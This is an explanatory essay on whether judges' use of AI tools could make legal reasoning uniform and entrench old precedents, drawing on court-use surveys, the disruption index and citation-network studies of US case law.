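# Whether widespread AI assistance homogenizes judgment and entrenches past precedent

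## What would it mean for AI to make judgment uniform?

Judges, law clerks and lawyers have begun to put legal questions to AI systems, and most of them choose from a short list of products. Some legal writers worry that this will make court decisions more alike and old rulings harder to displace. The first effect, homogenization, means that different people who face the same problem use the same answers, arguments and sources. The second, entrenchment, means that courts rely even more on decisions they already rely on heavily, and less on newer or lesser-known ones. One can happen without the other, since ten judges could all adopt the same new theory. Courts are a good place to study both effects because judges publish their reasons and cite their sources, so researchers can count the citations.

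### How courts use earlier decisions

In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Canada, much of the law comes from judges' decisions rather than statutes. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow or take into account. Its holding, the rule the court needed to reach its result, carries more weight than the judge's other remarks.

Whether a court must follow a precedent depends on where it sits in the court hierarchy relative to the court that set the precedent. A trial court hears the witnesses and finds the facts. The losing side can go to an appeals court, which mostly checks whether the trial judge got the law right. A supreme court sits at the top and chooses a small number of cases to decide. A decision is binding authority for lower courts in the same hierarchy, which must follow it. For other courts it is persuasive authority, which they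 may follow if it convinces them. A federal trial judge in Texas, for example, must follow the US Supreme Court and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for that region. A ruling from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is only persuasive in Texas.

Judges have some discretion even under a binding precedent. They can distinguish it by finding that the new facts differ in a way that matters, and a supreme court can overrule its own past decisions. Judges have the most discretion where no binding decision settles the point. The result may then depend on which persuasive cases the judge happened to find and read, and people now use AI tools to find and read cases.

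Judges also have to explain their decisions. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal cases about AI, describes a written opinion as setting out the factual background, procedural history, legal analysis and references to precedent. The losing party needs those reasons to decide whether to appeal, the appeals court needs them to review the decision, and later courts need them to follow it. Writing the reasons down is also a check on the judge, because an argument that seemed sound at the hearing may turn out to be flawed. There are exceptions, since juries give no reasons and US appeals courts decide some cases in a line, but most legal doctrine comes from these written explanations.

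### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each small piece of text that could come next. The software picks one, adds it, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to what actually came next in the training text, then adjust them further towards answers that people rate as helpful. The model does not look up cases in this process. A decision discussed in thousands of documents affects the model much more than one mentioned in three, which is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that the model's answers will lean towards famous cases.

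Legal research assistants add a step called retrieval, in which the software searches a database of cases for passages that match the question. It gives the best matches to the model, which uses them to write an answer with citations. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, explains that retrieval can reduce but not eliminate hallucination, the production of fluent but false text. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of US public defenders, cites a test in which the AI tools of Lexis and Westlaw, the two big legal databases, gave incorrect information 17 to 34% of the time, against 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced.

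Retrieval can also make AI output more uniform. If one search engine ranks the same ten passages first for everybody, even quite different models will write from the same material. Precedent also changes with each decision, and in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, called it "unclear and undocumented" how systems handle this.

### Outcomes, reasons and authorities

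"Uniform judgment" can mean at least three things: judges reach the same outcomes, give the same reasons, or cite the same authorities. Judges can agree on one of these and differ widely on the others, as the following hypothetical dispute shows.

A marina's contract disclaims liability for damage to boats "from any cause". An employee ties a boat up badly, the boat sinks, and the owner sues. Ten judges, each in a different region, get identical versions of this case, and no binding decision settles it for any of them.

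Suppose all ten order the marina to pay. Four hold that a clause like this covers carelessness only if it mentions carelessness, and they cite an old shipping case. Three hold that the clause is unfair to consumers and cite a recent decision about gyms. The last three find that the owner never saw the clause before paying and cite a case about parking tickets. The ten decisions have the same outcome but rest on different reasons and authorities.

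Suppose instead that all ten judges apply the same rule, that the clause counts only if a reasonable customer would have noticed it, but each takes the rule from a different local decision. Six think a customer would have noticed the sign at the gate and four think not, so their reasons agree while their authorities and outcomes differ. In another version, all ten cite the same two cases, the shipping case and a decision that enforces contracts as written. Five follow the first and explain the second away, and the other five do the reverse, so their citations are identical but their reasons and outcomes differ.

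The appropriate response depends on whether outcomes, reasons or authorities become uniform. Uniform outcomes are appealing because a boat owner who loses in one region but would have won in the next has a fair complaint. Uniform reasons are less clearly desirable, because a higher court that has to choose a rule learns more from three worked-out arguments than from one argument repeated ten times. Uniform authorities mainly affect future cases, since lawyers find the cases that judges have already cited. The three are also not equally easy to measure. Citations are simple to count, outcomes take some coding, and deciding whether two judges gave the same reason often requires judgment. Evidence that citations have become more uniform therefore doesn't establish that reasoning has.

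### The worry, and the links it depends on

*Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a 2026 column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, describes a judge who asks a tool to summarise the facts of a case or synthesise the relevant law, puts some of that text into the judgment, and gradually shifts from author to editor. If many judges start from machine text, the column argues, their arguments, ideas and language will drift towards the tendencies of the tools, and the common law will have fewer directions in which to develop. The result would be a body of law that "stops sounding, and reasoning, like many minds". Anyone can check a fabricated citation against a database, but this kind of drift contains no single error for a reader to catch.

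The columnist sees far more risk when a judge lets a tool draft all or much of a decision and then edits the result than when a judge asks it only to check grammar or help with a stubborn sentence. A draft settles the order of the issues and the choice of cases before the judge has worked through the problem, whereas a grammar check acts on reasoning that already exists. Quebec's courts drew a similar line in 2026, allowing judges to use AI to revise their own text but not to draft reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*).

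The column also concedes that some conformity is good, since precedent exists to constrain judges, but it wants that conformity to come from thoughtful judges rather than from training data and developers' choices. That seems reasonable, but the column's prediction goes further than its evidence. It relies mainly on studies that compared AI-written essays with human-written ones, and judges have much less freedom than essayists because they work with a statute, arguments the two sides have already chosen, and what may be binding cases. The column's most relevant evidence for courts is a study in which ChatGPT wrote over 140,000 legal memos and systematically recommended prosecution, even on minimal evidence. That study shows a tendency toward one outcome, but it provides little evidence about whether the range of reasons or citations narrows.

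Taken apart, the worry is a chain of four claims, and each of them can fail.

1. Models' answers lean towards settled authority. A tool that ranks recent decisions first might lean the other way, and so might any tool if the lawyer asks it for novel arguments.
2. Different models lean the same way. If they don't, sameness grows among the users of each product but not across the whole court system.
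3. Users adopt what the tool offers. A judge may instead treat the answer as a first pass, read the cases, and end up somewhere else.
4. The resulting sameness weakens the correction of errors. Disagreement between lower courts is one of the things that alerts a higher court to a problem, and a mistake that everybody shares raises no such alarm. On the other hand, a shared mistake may be easier to fix, since one ruling disposes of it everywhere.

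A little arithmetic shows how the first three claims combine. Let *b* be the share of judges who would cite a particular case without AI, *m* the share of AI answers that recommend it, *u* the share of judges who consult AI on the point, and *f* the share of those who take the recommendation. If the judges who use AI are otherwise like the rest, the share who cite the case becomes

*b* + *u* × *f* × (*m* − *b*).

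Suppose 40% of judges would cite a case without AI, and 90% of AI answers recommend it. If 30% of judges consult a tool and half of those follow it, the share citing the case rises to 47.5%. If every judge consults one and 90% follow it, the share reaches 85%. If half the users in the first scenario instead have a rival tool that recommends the case only 10% of the time, the average recommendation rate falls to 50% and the share rises only to 41.5%. So a strong lean in the models has little effect unless many judges use and follow them and the tools lean the same way.

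Entrenchment comes from repetition. New opinions enter the databases and, later, training text. If judges' unaided habits came to follow the new citations, the next round would begin at 47.5% instead of 40%, and each round would shrink the gap to 90% by another 15%. Small effects could add up this way, but only if nothing counteracts them, and a single overruling by a supreme court would counteract them strongly.

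### How far courts already use AI

The best figures on *u* come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the types of court studied. The response rate was 22.3% (112 judges). Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had.

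Even the headline figure for how many judges use AI is uncertain. When a second question asked what the judges used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the tools. Judges interested in AI may also have been more or less likely to respond. If none of the judges who ignored the survey use AI, the share of users in the sample falls to about 14%. That is surely too low, but the replies alone can't rule it out.

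How the judges use AI matters more here than how many have tried it. They most often used it for legal research (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Judges reported more research use by clerks and others in their chambers (39.8%), and they may not know about all of it. Machine-drafted reasons, the practice that most troubles the Slaw columnist, were therefore rare among these judges at the end of 2025. The more common use, research, first affects which authorities a judge sees and only later, if at all, the reasons.

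Use was also concentrated in a few products. Of the judges surveyed, 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. No other product came close except CoCounsel, which belongs to the same company as Westlaw. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides little evidence about the courts that make most binding precedent.

Even judges who don't use AI read filings from lawyers and litigants who may. In a random sample of US federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, an AI-text detector flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. These figures show that AI text reaches judges, but because complaints mostly set out facts, they don't show that it changes which precedents judges see.

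Sargeant reports that courts in England and Wales have given judges Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their own computer system since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first to confirm in a reported decision that he had used it, to summarise the parties' documents. The Judicial Office also bought 300 licences for the fuller Copilot 365 for senior "leadership judges", according to *Courts* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the justice minister Sarah Sackman. Far more judges may have access to these tools than use them.

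In public, senior English judges mostly describe using AI after they have done the thinking. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, has used Copilot to look for inconsistencies in his own draft judgments. He explained in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) that when a judgment must be anonymised, the judge writes it in the normal way and the tool then suggests what to remove. Both uses are near the grammar-checking end of the Slaw columnist's scale. Summaries of evidence and argument, which Scottish Legal News' *England* lists among the judiciary's pilot projects in October 2026, are nearer the middle because a summary determines what the judge notices.

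*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States and finds the American courts the most cautious. Brazilian courts are building their own generative systems to cope with the highest rate of litigation in the world. China's Same Type Case Reference system uses software that finds analogous cases and drafts judgments, and its judiciary has a national foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that others can build on. If all of a country's judges work from one such model, they share its influence whether or not rival models would have agreed with it.

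## Does case law harden as it grows, even without AI?

If AI tools entrench old precedents, they will add to any entrenchment that courts already produce. Legal writers call this entrenchment ossification, meaning that new decisions seldom change which earlier cases courts rely on. Researchers have looked for ossification in the citations of nearly four million US opinions, almost all written before judges knew about language models.

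### What a citation does and does not show

Researchers build a citation network by treating each decision as a point and each citation as an arrow from the newer decision to the older one. Software finds the citations by scanning opinions for references such as "347 U.S. 483", the volume and page where *Brown v. Board of Education* begins. A decision's outgoing arrows stay fixed after publication, but incoming arrows can accumulate for centuries. Courts still cite *Marbury v. Madison*, decided in 1803. But Chang and Miller (2024) found in *Decay of Precedent* that 10% of the published opinions in their sample had never been cited.

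Judges cite cases to follow, distinguish, criticise or overrule them, and a citation network doesn't record which. *Common Law Evolution and Judicial Impact in the Age of Information* (Whalen, Uzzi and Mukherjee, 2017) reviews earlier research in which habit and prestige affected what judges cited, and in which judges cited opinions by judges of the other political party less often than chance would predict. A clerk may also copy references from a lawyer's brief, while a case that changed the judge's mind may go uncited. Across many cases, though, citations do track importance. Heavily cited Supreme Court decisions also tend to have drawn more briefs from outside groups and more coverage in the New York Times.

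### The disruption index, step by step

A citation count shows how much courts use a decision, but not whether it replaced earlier ones. To measure that, researchers use the disruption index, *D*, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed to study patents. It rests on the idea that later judges will cite a new decision without the older ones if it has made them obsolete, and alongside them if it has merely joined them.

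To compute *D* for a decision, first list its predecessors, meaning the cases it cites. Then find every later case that cites the decision, any of its predecessors, or both, and sort these later cases into three groups:

- *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number that cite the decision and none of its predecessors.
- *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number that cite the decision and at least one predecessor.
- *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number that cite at least one predecessor but not the decision.

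The index is

*D* = (*n<sub>i</sub>* − *n<sub>j</sub>*) / (*n<sub>i</sub>* + *n<sub>j</sub>* + *n<sub>k</sub>*).

Suppose 100 later cases cite a new decision, its predecessors, or both. Forty cite only the new decision, 25 cite both, and 35 cite only the predecessors. Then *D* = (40 − 25) / 100 = 0.15.

The score is 1 when every later case cites the decision without its predecessors, and −1 when every later case cites them together. A score near 0 can mean either that later cases split evenly between these two patterns or that nearly all of them cited only the predecessors.

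### Two centuries of American opinions

In *Increasing volume and decreasing disruption in US case law*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the index to the Caselaw Access Project, a digitised collection of more than six million US state and federal decisions. In a 2025 revision, *When Common Law Ages*, they scored 3,976,542 opinions from 1800 to 2000. Average *D* fell throughout most of that period. In the first version, which covered slightly fewer opinions, it fell from 0.807 in 1800 to 0.003 in 2000, with most of the drop before 1900.

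Two rulings on racial segregation show what the scores are meant to capture. *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld "separate but equal" facilities, has a *D* of 0.03. It approved existing practice, so later judges had no reason to treat it as a replacement for earlier law. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held segregated public schools unconstitutional, scores 0.33, because judges who later faced segregation could cite *Brown* and leave out the older cases. The first version of the paper gave 0.02 and 0.24. The ranking is the same, but *Brown*'s score rose by more than a third, so individual scores deserve some caution.

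State courts' scores declined steadily, but federal courts' scores surged around the 1870s. Lee and colleagues attribute the surge mainly to Reconstruction, the remaking of the southern states and of federal law after the Civil War. One high-scoring decision was *Strauder v. West Virginia* (*D* = 0.34), in which the Supreme Court held that a state denied Black defendants equal protection by excluding Black jurors. The index did rise when historians would expect it to, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that it works. But *Strauder* applied the Fourteenth Amendment, which was little more than a decade old and had hardly any case law. A decision can score high because it displaced old authorities, which is the opposite of ossification, or because there were few to displace.

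The US Supreme Court stands out in every period's hierarchy of power and in the disruption scores. Its opinions are on average more than three times as disruptive as those of lower federal courts. State supreme courts also score higher than the courts below them, but by a smaller margin. The obvious reason is that lower courts must follow precedents that a supreme court can overrule. Some of the gap may also come from the index itself, which gives a score of 0 to any decision that nobody cites. Lower courts presumably issue more of those.

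### Precedent overload

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The first is precedent overload, the idea that case law has grown so large that no single decision can shift much of it. They estimate that the accumulated number of cases grows as population raised to the power 1.74, so when the population doubles, the number of cases multiplies by about 3.3 and the number of cases per person by about 1.7. Judges in a crowded field have many respectable authorities to cite, so they can include a new opinion or leave it out.

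There is more case law than anyone could read. According to an article for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, the official series of federal appeals decisions runs to about 5,000 volumes and five million pages. Reading it all at 200 pages a day, every day, would take a judge 68 years.

The exponent of 1.74 describes the accumulated stock of opinions, not the number issued each year. Because old opinions are never removed from the count, the stock would still outgrow the population if population growth slowed while each person generated the same number of cases per year. The exponent therefore shows that judges face more precedent per inhabitant, which is what overload requires, but not that society has become more litigious or more complex.

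### Polarization, and what the regressions can show

The second explanation is judicial polarization. The paper measures the Supreme Court's polarization in a given year by the spread of the justices' Martin-Quinn scores, which estimate each justice's ideology from their votes. It argues that lower-court judges write with the court that may review them in mind. When that court is divided, they can't predict its reaction, so they write cautiously.

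The 2024 version tests this with regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. The outcome is the average *D* of federal opinions in each of the 64 years from 1937 to 2000. The second model is the same as the first except that it adds the calendar year, which accounts for any steady trend.

| Factor | Coefficient without the year | Coefficient with the year |
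|---|---|---|
| Conservatism of the Court | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Polarization of the Court | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| Number of federal cases (logarithm) | −0.032 | 0.003 |
| Calendar year | not included | −0.001 |

In the first model, all three factors are associated with lower disruption. Adding the year barely reduces polarization's coefficient, but the coefficient for the number of cases becomes 0.003, well within the margin of error around zero. The number of cases therefore explains nothing here beyond what the passage of time does. This is a problem for the precedent overload idea but doesn't refute it, because the number of cases and the year rise almost in step, and a regression on 64 points can hardly separate them.

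Polarization, as measured, also can't account for most of the fall in *D*, because the ideology scores begin in 1937 and most of the fall happened before then. The revised paper uses year fixed effects, a separate adjustment for every year. Polarization takes a single value each year, so a full set of those adjustments already accounts for everything the polarization score could explain. Software can still report a coefficient for polarization by dropping one of the adjustments, but the coefficient then depends on which year it drops.

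Lee and colleagues rightly describe their findings as correlations, not causal effects, because their design can't separate the effects of a divided Court from those of everything else that changed in American law between the New Deal and 2000. In one illustration, the 2024 version also wrongly presents *Griggs v. Duke Power* (*D* = 0.39), on discriminatory hiring tests, as a product of Justice William Brennan's liberalism. Chief Justice Warren Burger, a Nixon appointee, wrote that opinion, and Brennan took no part in the case.

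### How much of the decline is arithmetic?

The heaviest objection to the result concerns the index itself, and it comes from a dispute about science. Researchers had used *D* to argue that scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, replied that the decline comes from the growth of citation itself. Their argument starts by rewriting the formula:

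*D* = *D<sub>nok</sub>* / (1 + *R*), where *D<sub>nok</sub>* = (*n<sub>i</sub>* − *n<sub>j</sub>*) / (*n<sub>i</sub>* + *n<sub>j</sub>*) and *R* = *n<sub>k</sub>* / (*n<sub>i</sub>* + *n<sub>j</sub>*).

*D<sub>nok</sub>* uses only the later works that cite the decision. *R* measures how many later works cite only the decision's predecessors, and has no upper limit. In the example above, *D<sub>nok</sub>* is 15/65, or about 0.23. Suppose the predecessors include one very famous case, so that 935 later cases cite only predecessors instead of 35. *D* drops from 0.15 to 0.015, although the judges who cite the new decision behave as before. A longer list of references is more likely to include a famous case. In the scientific papers that Petersen and colleagues examined, the average list grew from 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s.

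Longer lists also lower the score in another way. Suppose each predecessor has a 10% chance of being cited in any later case that cites the new decision. With one predecessor, 90% of those later cases cite the decision without it, and *D<sub>nok</sub>* is 0.8. With ten predecessors, and treating the chances as independent, only about 35% cite none of them, and *D<sub>nok</sub>* falls to −0.3, even though nobody's view of the decision has changed. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found both effects in 47 million papers, where average *D* fell steeply up to about 30 references and then flattened near zero. Average *D* followed much the same pattern in networks whose citations they had shuffled at random.

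This matters for courts because Lee and colleagues report that American opinions, too, cite more and more prior cases. They treat the longer lists as a sign of a denser legal system, and they may well be right. But longer lists would also lower *D* if judges had only become more thorough or had got better search tools, so a decline in *D* alone isn't enough to tell precedent overload from citation inflation.

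The paper supports its result with two variants of the index. *D<sub>20</sub>* counts only citations from a decision's first twenty years, so that older cases don't benefit from having had more time to collect them. *D<sub>nok</sub>* leaves out the later cases that bypass the decision. Each answers a fair objection, but neither eliminates the problem of inflation. As Petersen and colleagues point out, a time window shrinks all three groups in similar proportions, so *R* stays about the same. *D<sub>nok</sub>* removes the famous-predecessor effect but not the effect of longer citation lists.

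Some of the steep nineteenth-century fall in the disruption index probably reflects American courts acquiring American cases to cite. A decision with no recorded predecessors scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later case can cite what the database doesn't contain. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes this problem in scientific databases, where missing references are most common in the early years. Early American judges relied on English decisions, which a collection of US cases leaves out, and the 2024 case-law paper mentions no step that removes opinions without recorded references. The average of 0.807 in 1800 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that almost every American judge was breaking with earlier law.

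Defenders of the index have answered some of these objections. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, excluded every scientific paper with no references and still found a drop of 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also shuffled the citations while keeping the number each paper made and received. *D<sub>nok</sub>* declined in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one. This is a good test and would be worth running on case law, but shuffling also breaks up the groups of related papers that share sources, and longer reference lists distort the index through these groups. On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a comment by critics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and elsewhere, alongside a reply from Park's team. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, called the reply a refutation.

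*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (February 2026) lists 105 studies that point towards decline, with exceptions in young fields. Studies that use the same index share its faults and so add less support, but some use text or economic data instead of citations. The legal result has no such supporting evidence.

The index may not pick out the right works. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested eight versions on 10.7 million papers, measuring how often each one ranked a celebrated paper, such as a Nobel-winning one, above an ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%. *D* averaged 47% and *D<sub>nok</sub>* 58%, while a plain count of citations scored 95%. No version passed both of their main criteria, including the alternative that Huang and Xie propose, which compares a paper with one predecessor at a time. The test is rough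 because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a famous paper need not be disruptive. Still, a lawyer looking for landmark cases would do better to count citations than to use the index.

The evidence still supports the claim that, over two centuries, judges became more likely to cite a new decision together with its predecessors, or to cite the predecessors without it. That is a narrower claim than "doctrine has hardened". Comparisons between opinions of the same period, such as those of the Supreme Court and lower courts, are more reliable than comparisons between 1800 and 2000, because their citation lists differ less in length.

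### Changes the index cannot register

Courts can change the law while still citing the old cases. In the marina example, suppose a state supreme court keeps citing the old shipping case, which held that a clause disclaiming liability covers carelessness only if it mentions carelessness. The court now reads that case as requiring the clause to name each kind of careless act, which almost no clause does. Lower courts follow the new ruling and habitually cite the shipping case alongside it, so the ruling's *D* is close to −1 even though it has transformed marina law.

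The score can also be high when the law hasn't changed. If a judge neatly summarizes a settled rule in one paragraph, later judges may cite that summary instead of the original cases. The first error, a low score when the law has changed, is probably not rare, because common-law judges often present a new rule as what the precedents meant all along.

The figures also stop at 2000. The database runs to 2020, so every scored opinion had at least twenty years to attract citations, but the study doesn't cover later years. In 2006 the federal appeals courts lost the power to forbid lawyers from citing unpublished opinions, and the body of citable cases grew sharply. Anyone using *D* as a baseline for detecting the effects of AI would have to allow for that change. They would also have to allow for the average having already fallen to 0.003, which leaves it little room to fall further if it behaves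 as it has.

### How old are the cases that influential opinions cite?

Whalen and colleagues avoid the problem of displacement by looking at the ages of the cases an opinion cites. An opinion's reach is the average age of those cases. Its range is the standard deviation of the ages divided by the average, which shows how much the ages vary relative to their size. An opinion from 1995 that cites cases from 1990, 1988, 1987 and 1985 has ages of 5, 7, 8 and 10 years, which gives a reach of 7.5 years and a range of 0.24. Real opinions usually have a much higher range. *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on housing discrimination, has a reach of 33.9 years and a range of 0.89.

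The study covers 19,234 US Supreme Court decisions from 1895 to 1994, along with decisions of the supreme courts of Canada and India. It sorts opinions into four types, according to whether reach and range were above or below average, and counts an opinion as highly influential if it was among the 5% most cited in the eight years after it came out. Opinions that cited mostly recent cases but spread their citations over a wide span of ages were more than twice as likely as other types to become highly influential. About a fifth of US opinions were of this type.

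In the American and Indian data, the pattern held after controlling for the year, the number of references and the importance of the cited cases. In Canada, with only 3,416 decisions, neither measure stayed statistically significant with all the controls included. The result is again a correlation, so it doesn't show that adding old cases to an opinion makes it influential. The authors suggest that some issues come to a supreme court in waves, which would lead an opinion to cite a cluster of recent cases and a few from the previous wave. Divided votes explain a little of the pattern, and ideology explains almost none of it. The ideology result seems to conflict with the link Lee and colleagues found between conservative courts and low disruption, although the two studies measure different things.

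Overruling doesn't explain it either. Opinions with a high reach are about two and a half times as likely to formally alter precedent as opinions with a low one, because a court that discards an old case has to discuss it. So the opinions that most openly change the law cite older authorities than the opinions that become most influential. Measuring ossification by the age of citations alone would therefore count many overrulings as evidence of it.

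The US Supreme Court's record over a century also suggests that judges do not rely on ever older cases. The average age of the precedents the justices cited stayed between roughly 10 and 30 years, whereas random citation would have made it rise almost in a straight line as the stock of precedents aged. Most precedents are cited mostly in their early years and rarely after three decades, so the cases in use keep changing even though new decisions rarely displace older ones outright. *Evolution of Common Law Systems*, a study of 760,000 federal opinions, finds that groups of related cases fade too, with over 90% of small citation clusters vanishing within twenty years.

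## Which doctrines last, and when do courts split?

Courts can keep applying a rule after they stop citing the decision that announced it, because later judges restate the rule and cite one another. The disruption index doesn't capture this because it scores one decision at a time. To follow a doctrine, researchers instead look for a citation cluster, a group of decisions that cite one another much more than they cite other decisions.

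### Finding clusters without reading the cases

Community detection divides a network into groups using only its links. The software doesn't know which court issued a decision or what the case was about. One common method gives each possible division a score, called modularity, which compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share that chance would put there:

*Q* = the sum, over all groups, of *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²

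Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network, and *L* is the number inside the group. *d* is the number of link ends at the group's decisions, so a link inside the group counts twice. The squared term is the share of links expected inside the group if every decision kept its number of links but the links were placed at random.

Suppose a network has four decisions about marina contracts and four about patents. Every pair of decisions on the same subject is linked, which makes six links within each subject. One patent decision also cites a marina decision, so there are 13 links in all. Putting all eight decisions in one group scores 0. Dividing them by subject gives each group 6 of the 13 links and half of the link ends, so *Q* = 2 × (6/13 − 1/4), or about 0.42. Two mixed groups, each with two marina and two patent decisions, score below 0. The software therefore separates the two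 subjects using only the links.

A network of thousands of decisions can be divided in too many ways for the software to try them all, so it usually starts with each decision in its own group and moves a decision into a neighbor's group whenever the move raises the score. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

Even a random network will split into groups with a positive score, so researchers need an outside check that the groups mean anything to lawyers. *Significant Communities in Large Sparse Networks* (2012) applied community detection to about 32,000 citations among more than 8,000 cases of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The citations supported the distinction legal scholars traditionally draw between that court's cases on specific rights and obligations and its cases on the division of power between the EU and its members.

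*The US Caselaw as a living system* (2025) links cases mainly by bibliographic coupling, which joins two decisions if they cite the same earlier case, even when neither cites the other. Two judges who decide marina cases in the same week can't cite each other, but coupling would connect their decisions if both cited the same shipping case. If a shared AI tool made judges' sources more alike, coupling should show it sooner than direct citations would.

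### Many clusters form and few last

*Evolution of Common Law Systems*, by a team that includes professors at ETH Zürich and Columbia University, applied community detection to 760,000 US federal opinions from 1790 to 2024, linked by 8.3 million citations. *Continuity and change in US legal tradition* uses a network of the same size from the same years and gives its source as the federal part of the Caselaw Access Project. That network covers the Supreme Court and the federal appeals and trial courts, but not state courts, which make most American contract and accident law.

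Federal case law seems to have had some lasting doctrines and many that changed quickly. The algorithm recovered the familiar court hierarchy and also found thematic links that cut across it. Hundreds of small clusters appeared in each decade, and the great majority disappeared within twenty years. But every major field, such as administrative law or civil procedure, had one line of citations that lasted at least a century, and competing doctrines developed alongside it during the 1900s.

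Nineteenth-century opinions on constitutional structure, federalism (the division of power between the states and the national government) and intellectual property are still closely tied to modern cases. Most other subjects formed stable clusters of cases only after the 1960s and 1970s. This is compatible with century-long lines of citations in every major field, because a few citations can reach back a hundred years even if the dense group of cases around them is much younger.

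A small cluster can disappear without courts having rejected its rule. A statute may have replaced the rule, or later courts may have absorbed it into a larger body of law. The 90% figure doesn't separate these cases from outright failures, so it doesn't show that courts try out hundreds of doctrines every decade and discard nine in ten.

The study's most important finding for AI is that clusters that gained an early foothold across many courts tended to last. Their survival did not depend on dominance by the Supreme Court or a few large courts. One plausible reason is that a single appeals court can abandon a doctrine confined to its region in one ruling, while a doctrine backed by twenty opinions from ten courts is harder to dislodge and reaches more lawyers.

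The finding is a correlation, though, and early spread may partly result from whatever makes a doctrine last. If a new federal statute produces lawsuits everywhere, courts across the country will write about it at once and keep doing so for as long as the statute stands. A persuasive rule may likewise spread early and last because judges think it right. In either case, giving a weak rule the same early spread wouldn't make it last.

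### How quickly opinions fade

A new cluster has limited time to gain that foothold, because judges soon stop citing most opinions. Chang and Miller measured how soon, using two sets of citations. The first contains about 217,000 citations that state supreme courts made in 2003 and 2019. The second contains about 260,000 citations to state supreme court opinions from 2003, made by American courts up to September 2018.

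Citations fell by a roughly constant proportion with each year of a case's age, a pattern called exponential decay:

*N<sub>t</sub>* = *N*<sub>1</sub> × *ρ*<sup>*t* − 1</sup>

*N<sub>t</sub>* is the number of citations to cases *t* years old, and *ρ* is the proportion that remains with each additional year of age. If *ρ* is 0.9 and judges make 100 citations to cases from last year, they make about 39 to cases ten years old and 14 to cases twenty years old. An older study by the legal scholar John Henry Merryman, cited by Chang and Miller, found that the chance of the California Supreme Court citing one of its own decisions halved about every seven years, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.91.

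Older cases might get fewer citations because courts used to write fewer opinions. To check, Chang and Miller divided the citations to each year's cases by the number of opinions from that year. The pattern held, and the curve fitted slightly better. The pattern also held for citations to a court's own decisions and to other states' decisions, and for public and private law.

Whether an opinion will be cited usually becomes clear early. In the forward-looking data, 60% of the 2003 opinions were cited within a year and 80% within three years. About a tenth (696 of 7,197) were never cited, and a first citation was very unlikely after year seven. These figures count citations from any court, including lower courts in the same state that had to follow the decision, so an opinion can count as cited without having any influence elsewhere.

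The age of the cases that judges cite varies by field. Opinions on trusts and estates typically cited cases about 20% older than those cited in constitutional opinions, while family law opinions cited cases about 22% younger and death penalty opinions about 28% younger. The judges' age, sex, party, ideology and legal education made no consistent difference to the age of the cases they cited.

Westlaw's editors grade how fully an opinion discusses each case it cites, from a passing mention to a full examination. Cases that judges examined fully were typically about 38% younger than cases they only mentioned, after adjusting for subject, state and other factors. Chang and Miller suggest that courts focus their effort on recent decisions that have not yet become part of background law. If so, a decline in citations to a case is weak evidence that its rule is losing force.

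### A rule that almost settled

Citations can't show whether courts agree on a rule, so someone has to read the opinions. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, did this for the economic loss rule, which helps separate contract law from tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessness, for which someone can sue without having a contract. Under the rule, a person who has lost only money can't sue in tort. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, the homeowner can't use tort law to recover the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort if the rain ruins the furniture, because the defect has then damaged other property.

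The researchers found 461 state appellate decisions between 1970 and 2005 that applied the rule to construction disputes. They chose construction because the industry is similar across states and changed little over the period, so differences between courts should mostly reflect differences in law. State courts have final authority over their own state's law, so a disagreement between courts in different states can last indefinitely.

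The researchers read each opinion and recorded whether the court applied the rule or made an exception. Courts made exceptions in 171 cases. In 114 of those, the exception was one that most states accept, such as fraud or damage to other property. The other 57 relied on "idiosyncratic" exceptions, meaning ones other courts had rejected in similar cases. Colorado's courts, for example, let homeowners sue builders for careless work that causes only financial loss, but courts in neighboring Utah don't.

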